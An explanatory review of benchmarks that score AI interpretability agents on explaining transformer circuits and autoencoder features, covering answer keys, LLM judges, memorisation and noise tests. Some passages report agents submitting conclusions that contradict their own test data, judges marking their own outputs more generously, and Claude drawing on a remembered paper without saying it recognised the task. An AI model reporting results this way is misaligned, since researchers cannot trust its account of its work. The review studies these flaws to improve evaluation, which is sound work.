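When researchers build a transformer from a program, they also know what each component is for, so they can mark an agent's explanations right or wrong. In June 2026, Khan and colleagues released AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of 84 circuits built this way, with 163 components in total. They used it to test their own agent, HyVE, with four language models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-30B, a much smaller open model.

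### Training a transformer to follow a program

Transformers compiled with Tracr don't look much like normal ones; for example, most of their weights are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to copy the compiled ones, component by component. They paired each component of a compiled model with one in the same layer of the new model, choosing attention heads at random. The new model also had spare heads that played no part in the program.

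The training rewarded correct outputs and also used activation patching. For example, in frac_prevs, the task of computing the running fraction of "x", the training might run both models on c, x, a but replace each first-layer MLP's activations with those from c, c, a. The compiled model then outputs 0, 0, 0, and the training pushes the new model to do the same. This forces the new model's MLP to carry the same information as the compiled model's MLP it was paired with.

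The training also patched the components with no part in the program, and penalised the model if its output changed. This is necessary because spare components could otherwise affect the computation and cancel each other out. Suppose one component is meant to compute 3x + 2, but a spare component adds x and another subtracts it. The model would still get every answer right, and patching the main component would not reveal the spare ones, but patching either spare component would change the output.

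Gupta and colleagues stopped training only when a model passed both kinds of patching test on 100% of held-out cases. Replacing the activation of a component outside the circuit with its average did not affect the output, but setting it to zero (zero ablation) sometimes did. The researchers say this may mean that the circuits do not match the program exactly, though zero ablation is known to be unreliable.

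Khan and colleagues used 84 of the 86 models, leaving out the two based on the GPT-2 circuit for working out which of two people receives something. They wrote the answer key by tracing each component back to the program step it carries out. The key relies on the program for how a head distributes its attention, because the training tests check only what each component contributes to the output.

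An agent can't look up the answers in a paper, because nobody had published an analysis of these networks and the heads were paired at random. But the programs have been public since 2024, and frac_prevs is a standard example in the Tracr literature. HyVE also receives a few example inputs and outputs. Circuits have fewer than two components on average, so an agent that works out the task can often guess each component's role. For example, if the task is to compute a running fraction of "x" and the circuit consists of an early MLP and a later attention head, there is only one natural way to divide the work between them.

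### Five roles and three scores

HyVE gives each component one of five tags:

| Tag | Type of component | What it does | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | MLP | Detects a property of one token and gives a yes-or-no signal | 15 |
| Mapper | MLP | Converts the value at one position into another value | 72 |
| Combiner | MLP | Merges two or more earlier signals | 33 |
| Aggregator | Attention head | Summarises several positions, such as by counting | 32 |
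| Router | Attention head | Copies content from one position to another | 11 |

The first score is the share of components the agent tags correctly. A component's type rules out some tags, which makes guessing easier. Tagging every MLP as a mapper and every attention head as an aggregator would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%, without any experiments. The agent could not plan to do this because it isn't told how common each tag is, but 64% is still a better baseline than the 20% expected from picking tags at random.

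HyVE also writes a sentence about each component, which scores 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. Its description of the attention head in frac_prevs scored 0.5 because HyVE wrongly wrote that the head favours the "x" positions. In another task, a head counted how many times each token had appeared so far. An agent described it as mainly preserving information at positions containing "c", and this description scored 0.

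The last score is the share of circuits for which the agent describes the whole task correctly.

Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked the descriptions against the answer key, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two marks. A description that one judge marked correct and the other marked partly correct therefore scored 0.5. This precaution was sensible because both judges were also among the models being tested. On whole tasks, each judge gave its own descriptions slightly higher marks than the other judge did. For example, Gemini accepted 90% of its own task descriptions, while GPT-5.4 accepted 85% of them. Both judges ranked the four models in the same order on this score.

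To check the judges, two graduate students marked 110 component descriptions and 62 task descriptions without knowing which model had written them. Khan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The students agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.80 for components and 0.96 for tasks. The lower human mark also agreed well with the lower LLM mark, with a kappa of 0.75 for components and 0.86 for tasks. The judges therefore seem reliable enough for this job, which is easy because they only have to compare a description with the correct answer.

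### Results by model

| Model | Right tag | Component description | Right task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The best agents tagged about four in five components correctly, but their descriptions were considerably worse. A description score of 0.59 could mean that 59% of the descriptions were fully correct and the rest were wrong, or that 18% were fully correct and the rest were partly correct.

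A correct tag can be weak evidence of understanding. Qwen chose the right tag for 67% of components, barely above the 64% from the fixed guess, and understood only a quarter of the tasks. Claude's 79% is about two-fifths of the way from the fixed guess to a perfect score.

Claude's and Gemini's scores on tags and component descriptions are too close to say which agent is better, but Gemini's lead on whole tasks looks real. When Khan and colleagues ran each agent three times on 31 of the circuits, Gemini averaged 0.86 on whole tasks and Claude averaged 0.72, and the scores varied by no more than about 0.05 between runs.

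### Why the best test plans did not give the best explanations

The students also rated HyVE's plans for testing its hypotheses on a scale from 0 to 2. A plan scored 2 if it tested the hypothesis directly and 1 if it was relevant but incomplete. On a sample of 17 components, GPT-5.4's plans averaged 1.71, Gemini's 1.41, Claude's 1.24 and Qwen's 0.71. But GPT-5.4's final explanations ranked third on every measure.

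The problem was its code, which ran without an error only 52% of the time. Because HyVE treats ambiguous results as refutations, even a well-planned experiment can lead it to reject a correct hypothesis and replace it with a worse one if the code is broken. Among the three commercial models, GPT-5.4 left the most components without a supported hypothesis.

HyVE allows five attempts per stage. If each had an independent 52% chance of working, all five would fail less than 3% of the time. GPT-5.4's failures must therefore have been concentrated in certain experiments, or the code that ran must often not have carried out the full test.

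Claude's code, by contrast, nearly always ran, but its plans often tested only part of the hypothesis, as with the attention head in frac_prevs. Claude was the most likely to end up with a supported hypothesis, though some of those hypotheses had passed a test they were very unlikely to fail.

The three commercial models were much better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. One of the researchers checked whether each hypothesis followed from the agent's own observations. For each commercial model, the hypotheses for 16 of the 17 components fully did, compared with only seven for Qwen.

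In a run on a spam-detection circuit, the agent observed that an MLP in the first layer had strong, stable activations dominated by a few neurons. It then hypothesized that the MLP detects spam patterns at particular positions by combining information from earlier tokens. Nothing it had seen suggested this, and an MLP can't access other tokens by itself. The agent planned to patch the MLP at the spam words and ablate one neuron, which would not have tested the claim about earlier tokens. According to the answer key, the MLP checks whether each word is on a list of spam words.

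The plan ratings are the weakest part of the evidence. The two students agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.46), so Khan and colleagues left plan quality out of the benchmark's official scores. The sample was also small. GPT-5.4's lead is probably real, because the LLM judges also put it well ahead when they rated the plans for all the components, but the order of Claude and Gemini is uncertain.

### Right answers without evidence

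To find out how much each stage helps, Khan and colleagues ran HyVE without its observation stage, and then without its validation stage. In the second case, the agent's first hypothesis became its answer, with no causal test:

| Model | Description: full | No observation | No validation | Task: full | No observation | No validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
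| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Both stages clearly helped Claude and Gemini. They made little difference to GPT-5.4, as we would expect if half of its code fails. The differences for Qwen are mostly too small to support a conclusion.

Without validation, Claude ran no causal tests but still chose the right tag for 73% of components, compared with 79% when it ran them. Most of HyVE's score on this benchmark therefore comes from looking at activations and making a sensible guess.

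The comparison with Claude Code supports the same conclusion. Claude Code skipped causal tests in more than half of its 31 runs but described the tasks as accurately as HyVE did. HyVE did better on the individual components, in both tags and descriptions. This makes sense because an agent can often infer the task from the example inputs and outputs, but different networks can produce the same outputs in different ways.

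Untested guesses do well here partly because the circuits follow programs that a person or GPT-4 would naturally write. An agent that recognises the task can think of the obvious program and match its steps to the components. Networks that nobody designed may do something less obvious. For instance, an agent that saw only Llama 3.1 8B's answers to questions about months could not tell that the model uses ordinary addition instead of moving around its circle of months.

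The benchmark gives a lucky guess the same score as a tested explanation. Outside the benchmark there is no answer key, so readers need to know whether an explanation was tested, and a score based only on final answers doesn't show this. The benchmark would be more informative if it also gave credit for evidence, for instance by counting a description as correct only if the agent had run an experiment that could have disproved it. But someone would have to judge the experiments, and the human raters agreed less on that than on any other judgement.

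### An addition circuit in Llama 3 8B

The addition circuit in which HyVE identified a backup head came from ordinary training, not from a program. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) had studied how Llama 3 8B answers sums such as A + B + C. They replaced each token's activation after the first 15 layers with its average over prompts that had the same token in the same place but random numbers elsewhere. This removes any information about the other numbers from the token's activation. The model still gave the right answers, so it doesn't need to start adding in those layers.

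They then let only the last token read from other tokens, and only in the next two layers. The restricted model still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right. Those two layers have 64 attention heads, and removing 59 of them still left accuracy at 95.5%. Of the remaining five, one attended mainly to A, one to B and one to C.

For the HyVE test, Khan and colleagues took these five heads and added three MLPs and two late attention heads. They worked out the role of each component through their own experiments on 99 sums:

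| Component (layer and head) | Role | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Head 16.21 | Carries A to the last token | 19% |
| Head 15.13 | Carries B | 37% |
| Head 15.3 | Carries C | 75% |
| Head 15.31 | Backup for C | 98% |
| Head 16.1 | Second backup for C | Little or no drop |
| MLP 20 | Helps with the arithmetic in an unclear way | 74% |
| MLP 29 | Related to the answer but not needed | 100% |
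| MLP 31 | Related to the answer but not needed | 99% |
| Head 26.3 | Related to the answer but not needed | 100% |
| Head 28.18 | Related to the answer but not needed | 100% |

The last four components were deliberately chosen to mislead the agents. The logit lens suggests that these components help produce the answer. For head 28.18, the correct answer was among the top three tokens in 45% of the sums. But Mamidanna and colleagues found that the answer is already visible in the model's activations from around layer 24. Later components can add to a score that is already the highest, in which case removing them doesn't change the answer.

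MLP 31 had the strongest signal, with the correct answer in its top five tokens for 57% of the sums. But it also gave almost equally high scores to the numbers being added, averaging 15.7 for the answer and 15.1 for A, so the signal was hardly specific to the answer. An agent could have discovered this by comparing the answer's score with those of a few other numbers.

Three people rated the agents' descriptions of the ten components:

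| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini did as well as any model on the small circuits, but here it identified only one role correctly. According to Khan and colleagues, it often mistook correlation for causation. For example, it assumed that a component produces the answer because the logit lens finds the answer in the component's output. The trap explains at most four of the seven wrong descriptions, so Gemini also misdescribed at least three of the other components.

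The benchmark doesn't penalise this habit, because every component in it belongs to the circuit. HyVE's standard instructions to the agent include a statement that the listed components are causally relevant to the task. If Khan and colleagues kept that statement for the addition circuit, they gave the agents false information about four of the ten components. Claude and GPT-5.4 still mostly reached the right conclusion.

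The label "not needed" is also slightly crude. Replacing MLP 29's activation with its value from a different sum raised the score of that sum's answer, but never by enough to change the model's output, so an agent could reasonably have called this MLP a minor contributor. With only ten components from one circuit, the gap between Claude and GPT-5.4 could be due to chance, but Gemini's result is too poor for chance to explain.

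Khan and colleagues note that the original study of this circuit came out after the models' reported training cutoffs, so it was probably not in the agents' training data. This is less certain for Claude, because the study dates from September 2025 and Anthropic lists a training data cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reliable knowledge up to August 2025. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives only the August date. Even if Claude was trained on the study, the study would have shown it which heads carry A, B and C, but not that head 16.1 is a backup. The study also reports that heads 26.3 and 28.18 consistently predict the correct answer, which could have misled Claude.

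### What the benchmark leaves out

In every test, someone had already located the circuit and given the agent a list of its components. In a new model, the agent would first have to find the circuit, and any mistake there would affect every later step. The benchmark models are also tiny and perform one algorithmic task each, whereas a component of a real language model may take part in many. Gupta and colleagues regard their networks as a minimum test that a method must pass before it can be trusted on a large model, though a method that passes might still fail there.

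The results may also understate what agents can do now. All four models date from before mid-2026, and newer versions have replaced some of them. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September. Better models probably make fewer programming mistakes, which would remove GPT-5.4's main weakness. It is less clear whether they also interpret their results more carefully.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, on a different interpretability task. The agent receives a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and must find which of the 131,072 features in a sparse autoencoder for the model Gemma 2 9B best represents it. It writes its own test texts and sees how strongly each feature responds. The researchers compare its choice with a feature that experts selected.

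The agents came close to the experts in choosing features that respond to the right texts. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100, and the experts scored 98.9. A score of 92.9 means that the feature responds more strongly to a text with the concept than to one without it about 96% of the time. When the researchers used the chosen features to steer Gemma's output towards the concept, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts scored 57.8.

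Tan and colleagues describe the gap in steering as a weakness in causal validation, but the agents could only measure activations while searching, not steer the model. Some of the experts' features also came from a public collection of features already known to steer well. The result shows that a feature may respond to the right texts but have little effect on what the model writes. It does not measure how well these agents would use causal tests if they had them.

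The agents' mistakes in reading their own data are more worrying. Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature for Portuguese that had responded more strongly to the English control text (4.50) than to the Portuguese original (3.81). GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, chose one that responded strongly to a medical history with no symptoms in it, and dismissed that response as negligible. In both cases the agent had designed a good test, then submitted its answer despite the evidence against it. But on another task, Opus 5 rejected a promising feature for cats after testing it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter" and seeing that it responded to the letters "cat".

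## Can published human findings serve as the answer key?

Researchers have also analysed circuits in real language models by hand. Using their published conclusions as an answer key could make tests more realistic than using circuits built from programs. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026) compares an agent's explanations with six of these analyses. The agent did fairly well, but Haklay and colleagues concluded that such comparisons can be systematically misleading.

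### The six circuits

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out the best known of the six in *Interpretability in the Wild*. It performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of identifying who receives something. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads use this to reduce later heads' attention to "John", the subject. Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

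| Task | Subject model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than: "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms: "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects: give the colour of one object in a list | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
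| Entity tracking: say what is in a certain box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components and 20 example prompts, and studied one component at a time. It could look up token positions, view attention patterns, apply the logit lens and patch activations, on the example prompts or on new ones it wrote. Its instructions required patching. It made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then sorted the components into groups by comparing their descriptions, without running more experiments.

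In one run, the agent studied a name mover in GPT-2 small, head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9). It found that the head attended strongly to the recipient's name. It tested whether this depended on the verb "gave" by trying "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", then tried prompts with three people and prompts about companies. It concluded that the head finds the person who isn't acting and promotes that person's name, but fails for companies. The published description does not mention this limit, so the agent may have found something new, but the scoring could not reward it.

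### Three ways to measure agreement

An LLM judge, GPT-5, scores component accuracy. It reads the agent's description of each component and matches it to one of the published group descriptions for that circuit. The score is the share of components that GPT-5 matches to the right group.

For **group description accuracy**, GPT-5 does the same with the agent's description of each group. A group's score is the share of its members that belong to the published group GPT-5 chose. The final score is the average over all the agent's groups.

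Grouping accuracy is the share of components that the agent puts in a group matching their published group. An algorithm pairs the agent's groups one to one with the published groups, choosing the pairing that makes this share as large as possible. The measure ignores the descriptions and needs no judge.

For example, suppose that heads A, B and C are name movers and D, E and F are S-inhibition heads. The agent forms the groups {A, B, D}, {C} and {E, F}. It describes the first two groups as copying names and the last as steering attention away from the subject. Its group description accuracy is (2/3 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.89. Its grouping accuracy is only 4/6, or 0.67, because {C} has no published group left to pair with.

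Some of these scores are easy to get without understanding the circuit. The two published groups in the greater-than circuit are the eight attention heads and the four MLPs, so an agent that sorted components by type would get a perfect grouping score. In entity tracking, 40 of the 64 heads belong to one group, so an agent that gave every head that group's description would score 63% for component accuracy.

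A description can also match the right group while containing a serious mistake. The agent reported that head 9.9 encodes structural information and not the name's identity. Wang and colleagues had tested this by passing names through the matrices that determine what the head copies. For each name mover, the input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The agent's own logit-lens results also showed the head promoting the specific name. GPT-5 would probably still have matched the agent's description to the name movers, because it fits no other group description nearly as well.

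### The agent did no better than a single pass

Haklay and colleagues also tested a one-shot baseline. They ran the same tools, including patching with ten randomly chosen alternatives, on ten of the example prompts and gave Claude Opus 4.1 all the results at once. Claude then described each component in a single pass.

Both systems came fairly close to the published explanations but didn't consistently match them, and the agent had no consistent advantage. The agent in *automating interpretability with agents* similarly only equalled a non-agentic method. Both systems received patching results, so this comparison doesn't show whether causal evidence is useful. It suggests only that letting the agent choose its own experiments didn't bring its answers closer to the published ones. The agent could still have produced better explanations if the published ones were wrong or incomplete.

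### Published labels can be wrong or incomplete

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) analysed the IOI circuit in Pythia-160M and described head 2.6 as a previous-token head. The agent did not consistently find this pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

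How the original study labelled heads may explain this. Tigges and colleagues scored each head for several known behaviours. They generally required a score of only 10%, plus evidence that removing the head made the model worse at the task. Their previous-token score is the average attention weight on the previous token, which can hide a lot of variation. A head that gives that token a weight of 0.9 in four cases out of ten and 0.05 in the rest would score 0.39. The researchers acknowledged that such thresholds can be arbitrary. They wanted to track how circuits change during training, and for that purpose applying the same threshold throughout matters more than describing each head exactly.

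The 42% figure shows that "previous-token head" is an incomplete description. It does not prove that the label is wrong for IOI, because the figure comes from general text and the label describes what the head does in sentences about two people. The agent had instructions to test its hypotheses on new prompts, so it was likely to find the head's other behaviour and could lose marks for reporting it.

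A label may also apply to only one version of a model. Tigges and colleagues found that head 4.6 in Pythia-160M acted as a name mover for part of training and then suddenly stopped. The answer key, which describes the finished model, lists this head as an induction head.

In entity tracking, the model reads a list such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and must complete "Box F contains the". The original study described 40 heads as value fetchers, meaning that they attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half of the examples. Head 15.5 attended most strongly to it in 90% of the examples, but head 14.13 in only 2%. When they applied the logit lens to head 24.5, the top token was one of the wrong objects in 66% of the examples.

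The description could still be true of the group. If each head has a slight bias towards the correct object, 40 of them together could pick it out reliably. But an agent that studies one head at a time would correctly report that head 24.5 usually promotes the wrong object, and this would count as a mistake under the answer key.

Sometimes later research improves on the published explanation. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the score of the correct name. They called these heads negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 10.7 on ordinary text. They found that when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. In "All's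 fair in love and", for example, it makes a second "love" less likely, which leaves more probability for "war". When they removed everything the head does except this, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

The answer key for GPT-2 still used the 2022 description, so an agent that discovered copy suppression would get no more credit than one that noticed only that the head lowers the scores of names. The key for Pythia-160M is worse in this respect, because it lists negative name movers and copy suppression heads as separate groups. If Pythia's negative name mover works like head 10.7, an agent could describe it correctly and GPT-5 could still match the description to the wrong group.

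Haklay and colleagues examined only some of the disagreements between the agent and the published work. Nobody knows how many of the agent's other apparent mistakes were errors in the answer key, so its accuracy scores could be too low. They could also be too high, since an agent is marked correct when it repeats a human error.

### The score ignores the research behind the answer

In the IOI task, the agent wrote new prompts to find where its hypotheses failed. One prompt mentioned the same person twice: "David and Lisa met David's friend. Lisa gave it to". This could show whether a head tracks a person's identity or the position of the name. Haklay and colleagues consider the ability to run such tests a major advantage of the agent over the one-shot system, which could not run them.

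None of the three measures takes into account how well an explanation is supported, so a lucky guess gets full marks, as it does on the benchmark that Khan and colleagues built. The tie with the one-shot system is therefore hard to interpret. The agent's experiments may have added nothing, or they may have given its explanations better support that the scores could not reflect.

### Claude could recite the best-known circuit

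Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit. They gave it the circuit's name and one example sentence, but no experimental results or web access. Claude named the 2022 paper and described the main types of head. It placed at least 16 of the answer key's 18 heads in the right groups, including all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads. It also placed two heads in the duplicate-token group that are not in that group in the answer key.

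GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit, though less accurately. It correctly identified two of the name movers but attributed the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

Signs that Claude remembered the paper would have been easy to miss. While working as the agent, it never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's terms. The clearest sign came from the one-shot system, which used the paper's term "name mover" to describe head 9.9. The prompts for each analysis stated the head's layer and number, which gave Claude enough information to recall the published answer. Even so, neither the agent nor the one-shot system reproduced the published explanations perfectly, which suggests that they did not simply copy what they remembered.

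Claude could also guess well without remembering a specific paper. Whenever the researchers asked about the entity-tracking circuit, Claude said it did not recognise the circuit. But it proposed that the model links each object to its box, stores the link, identifies the box in the question, and retrieves the object. This broadly agrees with the published explanation. A researcher who saw the same answer at the end of an agent's run might wrongly credit the agent's experiments.

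Only a few circuits in real language models have detailed published explanations, so researchers cannot easily find substitutes for those whose explanations models have already learned in training. The problem will probably get worse, because models newer than Opus 4.1, which dates from 2025, may have been trained on more of this research, including the appendix where Haklay and colleagues print the full answer key for all six circuits.

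### What happens when the results are scrambled?

To find out whether the systems relied on their data or on memory, Haklay and colleagues added noise to the results of every experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They shuffled each set of results at random and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0, the agent sees the real data, and at α = 1 it sees only shuffled data. The researchers tested α = 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, with three random seeds. Component accuracy barely changed up to α = 0.7, then fell substantially for both the agent and the one-shot system.

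Shuffling the experimental results made a difference, which rules out the simplest kind of memorisation, where Claude looks up each head's number in its memory and ignores the experiments.

The stable scores up to 70% noise could mean that Claude filled the gaps from memory, but noise of this kind also leaves much of the pattern intact. Suppose that the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and shuffling moves this value to a random word, such as "turnip":

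| α | "Mary" | "turnip" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

At α = 0.7, "turnip" has a higher probability than "Mary", but only "Mary" appears in the sentence. In the next prompt, the false peak would fall on a different random word and the true peak again on the recipient's name. An agent that compared several prompts could recover this pattern with no knowledge of the circuit.

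The fall above 70% does not show that Claude could have explained the circuit without having read about it. Claude may have remembered the right hypothesis and then confirmed it with clear data. The agent was also instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it might have abandoned a correct memory once the results stopped making sense.

A better test would give the agent real results labeled with the wrong head number. For example, researchers could tell the agent that it is studying head 9.9, a name mover, while its tools measure head 4.11, a previous-token head. If the agent still describes a name mover, its answer must have come from memory.

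### Scoring groups by swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a way to score the agent's groups without any published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. The method has five steps:

1. Take two attention heads in the circuit and swap the query and key matrices, which determine where each head attends. Run the model on 40 example prompts and measure how much its predictions for the next token change.
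2. Restore those matrices, then swap the value and output matrices, which determine what each head copies. Measure the change again.
3. Average the two changes to get the distance between the heads.
4. Repeat this for every pair of heads in the circuit.
5. Check whether heads in the same group are closer to one another than to heads in other groups.

To measure each change, the researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ:

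distance = ½ × (√JSD after swapping where the heads attend + √JSD after swapping what they copy)

For the last step, they use the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well separated groups are. If a is a head's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group, then

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.25 scores 0.6. If the distances were the other way round, it would score −0.6, a sign that it belongs in the other group. The score for a whole set of groups is the average over all its heads:

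| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average | One-shot, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
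| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The greater-than circuit has no score. Its eight attention heads form a single group, and a silhouette score needs at least two.

The agent's groups were clearly better than random ones, so its descriptions must reflect some real similarities between heads. But its groups were less tight on average than the published ones in every circuit, although the gap for coloured objects was tiny. The agent and the one-shot system were again about equal.

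The best runs matched or beat the published groups in several cases, but each was the best of fifteen attempts (three analyses of the circuit, with five groupings per analysis), while the published groups had only one. The published groups scored no higher than 0.21 on a scale that goes up to 1, so either the heads in those groups have little in common or swapping is a crude measure of what they share.

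Haklay and colleagues suggest using the silhouette score, which is higher when groups are tighter, to choose between runs when there is no answer key. They compared the ranking of runs by this score with the ranking by grouping accuracy, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 small and between 0.32 and 0.51 for acronyms, coloured objects and entity tracking. It was only 0.03 for IOI in Pythia-160M, so choosing the run with the highest silhouette score would not reliably have helped there.

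A tight group can have a completely false description, because the silhouette score does not use the descriptions. Swapping the descriptions of the name movers and the duplicate-token heads would leave every score unchanged. An agent could also group the name movers correctly but describe them as detecting punctuation.

The distances also have a weakness, because they depend on how much each head matters as well as on what it does. If two heads barely affect the output on the 40 prompts, swapping them will probably change little, even if one attends to commas and the other to names. Heads that do nothing useful in the task could therefore form a tight group. Comparing the effect of each swap with the effect of deleting both heads would help expose such cases.

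Checking the descriptions themselves requires using them to make predictions. For example, if the agent is right that head 9.9 works only on people's names, the head should not respond to company names in sentences the agent never tried.

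## Does running experiments give better explanations than one look at the data?

Most direct comparisons between agents and one-shot explanations use sparse-autoencoder features, because researchers can test an explanation of a feature by checking whether it predicts when the feature activates. Some agents did much better than one-shot explanations, but another only matched them, as did the circuit agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Much of the difference in results comes from how researchers score the explanations.

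### What an experiment can add

One-shot explanations usually come from the texts that activate a feature most, and those texts rarely show where the feature stops responding. *SAGE* (Han, Xu et al., 2025) describes a feature in Qwen3-4B with the one-shot label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The paper's agent tried "won't" and "don't", and the feature responded to neither. It responds to "can't", and more examples of "can't" would not have ruled out the broader label.

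*SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a language model to explain features using feedback from their activations, reports similar cases. One feature had a label about web development, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it. It responds to code in the programming language Dart. Another was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

Experiments can also separate what activates a feature from what merely tends to appear alongside it. Step-by-step reasoning often contains words such as "therefore", so a feature that detects those words can look like a feature for reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested supposed reasoning features by inserting tokens into texts and having a language model write counterexamples. They concluded that such features may pick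 up simple cues that accompany reasoning. Steering with them also changed benchmark results very little, according to the conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

The choice of experiments matters more than their number. On the benchmark built by Tan and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an average of 115 different test texts per task and ranked seventh of ten agents, while Kimi K3 wrote 39 and ranked first. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) found that sentences closely resembling those that activate a feature were better counterexamples for exposing explanations that were too broad.

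### Agents that beat one-shot explanations

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with one-shot labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that collects features and their explanations. GPT-5 wrote both sets of explanations, starting from the same kind of top examples. SAGE then tested several competing hypotheses on sentences it wrote itself.

The test covered 120 features from three models and used two scores. For generative accuracy, a language model writes new sentences from the explanation alone, and the score is the share that activate the feature to more than half of its maximum in the top examples. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between predicted and real activations on held-out text, much like OpenAI's score from 2023. These are the averages over all the layers tested:

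| Score | One-shot | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Generative accuracy | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Predictive accuracy | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The gain in generative accuracy is large, but this score measures the task SAGE practises, writing sentences that activate the feature. It also favours narrow explanations. If a feature responds strongly to ten words and the explanation names only one, every sentence written from that explanation could still activate the feature. Predictive accuracy would be lower because the explanation omits the other nine words, so the smaller gain in predictive accuracy is probably the better guide to how much SAGE's experiments helped.

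The agent in *From Input to Output*, called DAFI, uses a score that penalises both kinds of mistake:

input score = 2AB ÷ (A + B)

Here A is how often prompts that fit the explanation activate the feature, and B is how often near misses fail to activate it. An explanation that is too broad lowers A, and one that is too narrow lowers B. On 100 features from Gemma-2-2B, DAFI's explanations scored 82.1% at first and 91.4% after refinement.

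The same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote the explanations before and after refinement, so the comparison is fairly clean. But DAFI received its scores as it worked and kept the best of up to eleven versions, so some of the gain may be luck. SAGE scored 78.3% on this test, lower than DAFI's first guesses scored, which suggests a good starting hypothesis can matter as much as the experiments that follow.

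### Do refined explanations win more often than chance?

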